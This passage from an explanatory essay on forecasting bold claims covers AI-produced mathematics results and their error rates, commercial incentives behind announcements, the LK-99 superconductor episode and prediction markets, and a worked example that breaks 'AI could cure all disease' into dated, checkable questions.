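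Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, which is not high for mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that about 6% of 656 ordinary preprints posted before August 2026 had an error that meant reworking a central claim. The share fell to 1.5% among 137 posted in August and September, perhaps because more mathematicians now ask an AI to check their drafts. OpenAI's 0.4% covers only errors that were found within a day, so its true error rate is probably higher.

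The sign error affected three papers because they depended on each other. Another paper, on whether a computer can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. If that paper and the two results each independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

### How much did people contribute?

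How much human guidance the AI needed affects how many similar results to expect. If AI needs an expert's guidance, the number of experts limits the number of breakthroughs. If it needs only a short prompt, the main limit is the cost of computing.

A paper's author list doesn't settle how much of the work an AI did, because companies credit AI differently. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI credits recent papers to the company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, and the share that used it is probably higher. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, points out that authorship used to combine several roles, including having the idea, writing the text and answering questions about it.

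It is therefore more useful to ask who chose the problem, who had the main idea and who can explain the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the problem and guided Claude for months, Claude supplied a central idea, and nobody could yet explain the whole proof. Outsiders can't tell how much people helped with most of OpenAI's October results, because the company published the prompts for only ten of them.

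### What does the claimant gain?

A claimant's word is weaker evidence when they have a commercial interest in the claim. As with the Millennium problems, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds that the claim is true by a ratio, here the chance that the claimant would make the claim if it were true divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result has a 10% chance of being true. An independent expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so an endorsement raises the probability to 47%. An executive raising money would announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so an announcement raises the probability only to 14%.

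A strong commercial interest is thus a reason to stay close to the base rate, and a reason to go below it only if the claimant would be more likely to make the claim if it were false than if it were true. Once outsiders have checked a result, the interest hardly matters. OpenAI had a lot to gain from solving the Navier–Stokes problem, but that doesn't affect whether Lean accepts the proof.

Some bold claims from AI companies about mathematics have also come close to the truth. Hassabis's date for a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem was only about two months too early. Weil's claim about Erdős problems was false when he made it, but about four months later Scientific American reported that AI had found original proofs for at least two of them with little human help.

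Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who took Hassabis's remark seriously, told the Forecasting Research Institute that a forecaster has to be "a bullshit filter". Hassabis's remark was more credible than most because he was talking about work in his own company, so he knew things that outsiders did not, and because the deadline was close enough to embarrass him if he was wrong.

A promise to end most disease within ten years should barely change a forecast. No AI executive has inside knowledge of how drug trials that haven't started will turn out, and investors will have bought their shares long before the promise can be checked. Academics have interests too, since a striking paper can make a student's career, and so do critics who work for a rival company.

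### Which intermediate results should already be visible?

A true claim has consequences, and people can often check some of them quickly. In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at normal pressure and at temperatures up to about 127°C. Its evidence included a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet and a sharp drop in electrical resistance near that temperature. If the team was right, other laboratories that made LK-99 should have found that its resistance fell to zero.

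By late August, after dozens of attempts to replicate it, many specialists were confident that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor, according to the University of Illinois (2023). *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) traced the odd measurements to an impurity in the samples, copper sulphide, which changes structure when heated.

Prediction markets had become much too excited.

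| Stage | Market's probability that LK-99 was real |
|---|---|
| At first | About 20% on Manifold |
| Peak | About 60% on Manifold, 40s to 50s on the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi |
| After the copper sulphide explanation | About 10% |
| Later | 4% |

The Manifold figures for the start and the peak come from *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024). The last two rows come from the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, an archive of posts from that blog. The markets weren't all on the same question. The one on Polymarket, for example, required two independent replications by the end of 2023.

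In *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander argued that the prediction markets on LK-99 had followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. The best physicists he knew had been very sceptical, and the largest bets against LK-99 on Manifold came from superforecasters and other traders with good records. He had made a small profit betting against it himself.

The failed replications were strong evidence against the LK-99 claim. Suppose that LK-99 was so hard to make that a laboratory had a 50% chance of failing even if the claim was true. Five independent failures would then divide the odds that it was true by 32 (2⁵). Someone who started at 20% would end at 0.8%, and someone who started at 60% would end at 4.5%. The laboratories followed the same recipe, so their failures were not fully independent and five of them would have had a smaller effect than this, but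 there were dozens of failures.

### A worked example

"AI could cure all disease within a decade" is too vague to check. "Could" makes it almost impossible to refute, and people can argue endlessly about "cure". Three questions with dates make it testable:

1. **Drug design.** By 31 December 2030, will a major regulator have approved a drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule?
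2. **Alzheimer's disease.** By 31 December 2036, will a major regulator have approved a treatment that cut new cases of Alzheimer's dementia by at least 80% in a Phase III trial?
3. **Cancer.** In the final official statistics for 2036, will the age-adjusted US death rate from all cancers be at least 50% below its 2024 level?

The first question tests whether AI is producing medicines at all. The other two don't mention AI, so nobody has to argue about how much credit it deserves. Halving cancer deaths is much easier than curing cancer, so a "no" to the third question would clearly refute the original claim.

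| Question | Starting probability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Drug design | 25% | Rentosertib has slightly less than a 50% chance of approval, and its developer's schedule leaves only three months to spare |
| Alzheimer's disease | 3% | No treatment has yet prevented the disease, and a prevention trial can take seven years |
| Cancer | 2% | The death rate would have to fall by 5.6% a year, compared with an average of 1.3% since 1991 |

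These are rough judgements, and another forecaster might reasonably double or halve them. The original claim can't be more likely than its least likely part. It also requires cures for thousands of other diseases, so its probability is far below 2%.

Working backwards from the deadline gives earlier milestones to check. For cancer deaths to halve by 2036, most patients would have to be receiving the new treatments by about 2034, so regulators would have to approve them by about the end of 2032. At the average pace, their Phase III trials would have to begin by late 2028.

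| By the end of | Would raise the probability | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Of the first 50 AI-designed drugs to finish Phase II, at least 28 succeed | About 14 succeed, which is the industry's usual rate |
| 2028 | Drugs with very large effects enter Phase III trials for several common cancers | New cancer drugs still typically add a few months of life |
| 2028 | The PrevenTRON trial shows that trontinemab clearly delays Alzheimer's symptoms in healthy people | Treated people decline as fast as those on placebo |
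| 2030 | Rentosertib succeeds in Phase III, with results due in December 2029 | It fails, or recruitment runs a year late |
| 2030 | In Phase III trials, new drugs at least halve the death rate for three of the five deadliest cancers | No such results appear |
| 2030 | Regulators accept a fall in p-tau217 as evidence that a drug prevents dementia | Another drug improves the marker but not the patients |

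The first row uses 50 drugs because the current record covers only ten. If 28 of the 50 succeeded, the 95% interval would run from about 42% to 69%, which excludes the industry's 28% success rate.

The fifth row shows how much one sign can change a forecast. Suppose there is a 70% chance of seeing those trial results by 2030 if cancer deaths are going to halve by 2036, and a 3% chance if they are not. Seeing the results would raise the probability of halving from 2% to about 32%, and not seeing them would lower it to about 0.6%. National death rates will change later than trial results, but they still limit how likely halving is by 2036. If the rate falls by only 1.5% a year until 2030, it will have to fall by nearly 10% a year after that to halve in time.

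Each finding should change only the forecasts it bears on. If rentosertib failed, the probability for drug design would drop sharply, but the probability for cancer would hardly change. Another AI proof of a famous conjecture should have little effect on any of the three forecasts, because it would not shorten any trial. A rule that let companies finish prevention trials in one year would matter much more, especially for Alzheimer's disease.
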